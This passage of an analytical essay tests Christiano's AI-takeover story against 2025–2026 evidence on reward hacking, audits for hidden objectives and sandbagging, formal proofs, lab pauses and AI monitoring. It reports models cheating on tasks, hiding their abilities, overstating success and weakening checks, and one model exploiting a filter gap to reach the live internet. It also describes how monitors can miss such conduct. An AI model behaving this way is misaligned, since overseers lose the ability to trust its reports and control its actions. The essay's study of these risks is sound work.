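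It is also unclear whether competition caused the change. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked, so a monopolist that trained its model to please customers might get the same false claims. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence about training on approval than about competition. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a rival. The customers also never received the product, so nobody complained that the watch case was not silicone. Engineers in the 2021 story would have used such complaints to train the next model.

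In the story, competition acts mainly on the people who own the machines, whereas no owner in this experiment had to decide anything. Still, the trained Llama sold more and lied slightly more, and a company that looked only at sales would have kept it.

### Whether auditors find the problem

To look for cheating by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR checked for unusually high scores and had an AI monitor read through the model's work. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

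Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough idea of how much cheating escaped. The scores revealed three cases and the monitor found four, with two in common, which suggests a total of

3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

Together the two methods found five different cases, so about one more would have escaped both. These numbers are very small, and the estimate assumes that the methods miss cases independently. If cheating subtle enough to escape one method also tends to escape the other, the true total is higher. The cameras and audits in Christiano's story have the same limitation, because a hundred sensors with a shared weakness offer no more protection than one against an attack that exploits that weakness.

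Identifying a model's objective is harder than detecting its misbehavior. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the systems that rate AI answers. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

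This is encouraging, because the AI systems in Christiano's story also seek their evaluators' approval. But the experiment's training data included documents describing what the scoring systems supposedly rated highly, so a team could learn about the objective by searching the data well. If a system developed such an objective in ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team could not reliably tell them from models that had not been trained this way. Auditors of the machines in Christiano's 2021 story would face a similar problem, because those machines have a reason to look harmless.

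For now, auditors can read the reasoning that many models write out, an advantage that people in the story lose. METR built a classifier to search this reasoning for plans to cheat, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR then read the 15 most suspicious results and ten chosen at random, and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. A person could still check these results, unlike the late warnings from the story's watchdogs. Written reasoning does not always reveal cheating, however. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark in which models explained themselves explicitly in only 72% of cheating episodes.

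### Proofs that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people can sometimes safely trust work they have not understood. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, before anyone could have read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains their reasons.

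Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively against the fundamental rules of logic. A fairly simple program can do this checking. The result doesn't depend on why a step is useful or how persuasive it sounds, so an AI system gains nothing by making a wrong step look convincing. Checking can also keep pace with AI. People needed about 20 years of labour to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres. In 2026 Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

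People still had some checking to do on the Riemann proof. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers by different programmers also accepted the proof, which helped because Lean's own checker had contained an error earlier in the year. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

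Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks that also found no errors. He has been writing an explanation for human readers, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore trust the result well before they had a full account of why it was true.

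The same method works on some ordinary software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

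EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of this guarantee. It covers 239 entry points into the code, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing. They might still give the wrong answer, unless somebody has also stated exactly what the right answer is and proved that the program gives it.

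Everything therefore depends on the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns the equation

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ,

which has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is then a solution. Lean would reject any proof of this false statement. But if a careless wording turned a hard theorem into an easy one, Lean would accept a perfectly valid proof of the wrong thing.

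The post also discusses a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily be misled. Correct statements can also be very long. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions.

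In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that software has the same weakness, because people still have to review the definitions and the model of the machine, even if they don't have to review the proofs. He compares a database to a car's engine, since engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, and a user interface to the car's seat, since there is no formula for a good seat.

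Most goals in the 2021 story are more like the seat. Nobody can write an exact definition of a safe city, and any version a computer could check would have to refer to what sensors record. An AI system could prove that every camera will show peaceful streets while planning to fake the footage.

Proofs could still make the sensors harder to corrupt. People could demand a proof that a camera's software passes on exactly what its light sensor receives, and they would need to understand only the statement being proved. This would rule out some of the weaknesses that the story's machines deliberately leave in the equipment they build. It would not help against a scene staged in front of the lens, or a chip that differs from its design. But a machine would then have to do more to deceive people, and might have to do it where people could see it.

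### Steps the experiments can and cannot reach

These studies best support the early part of the story, in which systems satisfy a measure in ways that undermine its purpose and repairs fix only part of the problem. Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research group, searched records of people using AI to write code for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the records contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

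The claim that competition leads to worse conduct has much less experimental support, and none of these studies tests whether a company or a state would keep deploying a system it distrusted.

Experiments cannot test the later steps either, though for a different reason. Researchers can plant a deception and see whether auditors find it, but they cannot count the deceptions that everybody has missed. None of these experiments has followed a system that behaved well for years while waiting for a chance to seize the sensors. The cheating that METR saw in o3 was mostly blatant, and the model often described it openly. METR wrote that if that kind of cheating disappeared, it would have to check more carefully, because developers might have taught their models either to stop cheating or to hide it.

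## What companies and governments have done under rivalry

Christiano's story implies five things about how companies and governments behave while they compete over AI:

- They deploy systems despite dangers they already know about.
- When a system fails, they repair it and carry on.
- They prefer rules that cost them no ground against rivals.
- None of them halts alone.
- They leave more and more of the monitoring to AI.

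Events in 2025 and 2026 are only a partial test of these predictions. The machines in the story run factories and armies, while the best-documented recent cases involve a few months of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Motives are also hard to know. A company that blames its rivals for its speed may just want the revenue, and one that pauses may be trying to reassure investors or keep its staff.

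### Releasing a model with a known danger

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. Under this policy, OpenAI may not release a model at the lower level, "High", until safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development.

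On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model its first Critical rating. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that weekend saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

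So a known danger delayed this release by a few weeks at most. If the safeguards are good, that is sensible, because the framework exists to let OpenAI release dangerous models safely. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal group advises on them, but OpenAI's leaders, who also answer for the company's sales, can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

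It is less clear that rivalry was the reason. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that people used Astra so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company with no competitors would also want to sell a product in such high demand.

OpenAI did withdraw a model in at least one case. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were trying out on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. But only a limited number of employees were using the model, so OpenAI gave up far less by withdrawing it than it would have by withdrawing Astra. Neither case shows what OpenAI would do with a finished, profitable model whose danger it could not reduce.

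### Repairs that came with a pause

In the story, engineers add a penalty or a camera after each failure and the boom continues. OpenAI did more after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.) The largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards, as did many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security requirements. OpenAI also put stronger barriers between its models and the internet.

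About a month later, on 20 September, a model got past the barriers during a search exercise. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain-name filter and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted, in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its argument that the training was safe had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

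The Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the model escaped even though its training already penalised such escapes, which makes this case especially relevant to Christiano's story. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more work on alignment.

Anthropic then announced a delay of its own, which makes three cases in four months.

| | Length | What stopped | Stated reason |
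|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September to October | Up to 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent reached the live internet |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | The start of pretraining for the next model | Time to improve security and alignment |

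These pauses are evidence against the prediction that companies only patch problems. Abandoning a training run is expensive, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to research. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to pause again.

On the other hand, OpenAI stopped training to make repairs and resumed once it had made them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, eleven days after the escape. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to programmers kept running throughout, according to 北京商报. The people in Christiano's story would probably accept an eleven-day delay too, but like OpenAI, they don't wait to resume until they understand what the machines are doing.

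The company may have had several reasons for pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public and that OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate, but also thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to maintain confidence in American AI companies. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepts that putting safety first has downsides, but thinks maintaining that confidence justifies them.

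### What companies say they will do if rivals don't stop

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its closest rival carried on, which nobody does in the story. Anthropic's later delay also applied only to its own models. The pause and the delay were partial and short, but they show that a leading company can lose some weeks without being ruined.

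The companies' written policies fit the story better. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, admit publicly that it is doing so, and remain more protective than the other developer.

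These restrictions are real, but they let the least careful developer set the level that everyone else may approach. The reasoning behind the clause also applies better to some dangers than to others. If one model already gives terrorists useful instructions, a second may add little. But if two models each have an independent 5% chance of permanently escaping control, the combined risk is almost 10%, so the second developer adds nearly as much danger as the first.

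Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if it could not put the required protections in place in time. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company gave up this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors went ahead. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leading state in one of the race models behaves similarly, pausing because it will probably win anyway.

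Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* changed in a similar way. The first version, from May 2024, listed pausing development or deployment as a possible response if a model neared a dangerous level of capability before protections were ready. In February 2025 the company presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

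All three companies made some of their caution depend on what competitors do. This supports Christiano's claim about competitive pressure, although a company could also choose such wording simply because it doesn't want to be bound.

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November give a better measure of the pressure. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to pass a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic will therefore accept alone only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if everyone had to wait. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as the time a regulator would need to examine a model.

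Amodei called the delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial," according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), but investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors who expected the company to fall fatally behind would have reacted differently.

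### Trying to slow down together

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that AI companies agree on limits to how much more capable than people their systems may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. The company said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This may well be true, but OpenAI also had an interest in stressing it while asking for rules that would bind its rivals.

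The proposal leaves out the hardest parts: where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how difficult it is to get all the leading developers to agree. Although OpenAI sees competition as partly a problem, its *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

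Companies that coordinate also risk being sued. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In Critch's production web, boards fail to agree on restraint partly because of antitrust law. The suit makes that detail seem less far-fetched, though it doesn't prove that any agreement existed.

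Executives disagreed about how much antitrust law limited cooperation on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

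In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could set common tests, but it would need some power over companies that don't want to join.

### Rules that leave the pace alone

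In the story, governments pass effective rules as long as these don't make the country less competitive. The main American measure of 2026 fits that description. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

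An auditor can work while training continues, so none of this has to slow anyone down. The standards could still turn out to be demanding, but that won't be clear until the government publishes them and a company fails to meet one.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

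The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways and harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The people in Christiano's story avoid this kind of rule because it slows AI development.

These proposals show that some politicians would accept a slowdown in AI, but not that Congress would. Only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time half of the story's three-year boom would be over.

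Some AI companies have asked for rules that companies in the story's position would be expected to resist unless the rules covered every serious rival. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change developers' incentives and help them coordinate, and Amodei wants his waiting period in law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts the companies' sincerity. Curi and colleagues quote him complaining that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

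### Whether states will slow down

American officials have given almost the same reason that governments give in the story. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Later that month, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

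The two arguments don't fit together very well, because a country with a large lead can pause briefly with less risk of falling behind than one that is level with its rival. Condon also reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, so he might well refuse to slow down even without competition from China. His statements support the prediction about what states do, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry is the reason.

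The two governments are talking, however. At their September meeting, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) also describes plans for regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control".

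Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it does not limit how fast they build AI. The talks may matter more for making a joint halt possible, since an incident channel could make each side a little surer that the other would comply. Neither has publicly offered a joint halt, so the story's most important question is still untested.

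Governments agreed at United Nations talks in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In Christiano's story, states sign treaties against the worst offences as long as doing so doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The talks so far are consistent with that, though it is too early to judge, because no treaty exists yet.

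### Armed forces

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's work on drones, according to a memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop obtained. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating, about a year before the experts' deadline in Geneva. The plan suggests that the Pentagon expects to rely heavily on drones, but it doesn't show how much they will do without human control.

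In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's best AI is not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and Anthropic went to court.

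The Pentagon's turn from Anthropic to OpenAI seems to fit the story's account of competitive pressure only in part. Anthropic held back, and its customer turned to a rival within hours. But Anthropic did so despite serious consequences for the company, and OpenAI said its own agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it did not openly offer what Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon's main stated objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful uses the armed forces may make of a product, a position it could have taken without any Chinese rival.

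The next day, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir that reportedly ran on Claude at the time, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), in Newsweek, describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

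A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't rule out human review of every strike. If each target took one person 20 minutes to check, 14 people working around the clock could have covered them all. But a reviewer would have had to find the error in that time, and might have approved the strike anyway if they saw the same outdated information as the software.

If reliance on AI did contribute, Minab would be an example of an army acting faster than people can properly check its actions. If outdated intelligence was the whole cause, the same strike could have happened without AI. Neither explanation involves a machine deceiving its operators, which is the danger in Christiano's story. The public also learned quickly that the strike had hit a school.

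### AI that watches AI

The prediction about monitoring has the clearest support. OpenAI checks its models in several stages. Simple detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company is also using models to find weaknesses in its own barriers by attacking them. It expects that AI will soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models".

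OpenAI's practical reason for this is that the safeguards then grow along with the models. That reason would apply even if one company had no rivals, because people could not read everything that thousands of agents write.

People still make some of the decisions. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert about it is false. 北京商报 reports that during the September escape, the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), research jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds.

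Such a switch is useful only if something triggers it. METR reported in October that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had gaps. Since August, however, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitors depend partly on models' written reasoning, which can leave out cheating. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki said OpenAI designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their written reasoning.

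OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out plans for outside organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. By the end of the 2021 story, nobody can play a comparable role, because humans can no longer assess the monitors.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored everything would get about 17% less work out of them. This is a bigger burden than Christiano expected, since he thought sensors and audits would hardly slow people down, but OpenAI has accepted it.

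The rule about unexplained alerts is more cautious than anything in the story, where people carry on when they can't tell true warnings from false ones. The rule may be hard to keep. Suppose each false alarm stops a training run for six hours. One a week would take up less than 4% of the run's time, but ten would take up more than a third, and a company with a rival close behind would be tempted to raise the threshold for an alert.
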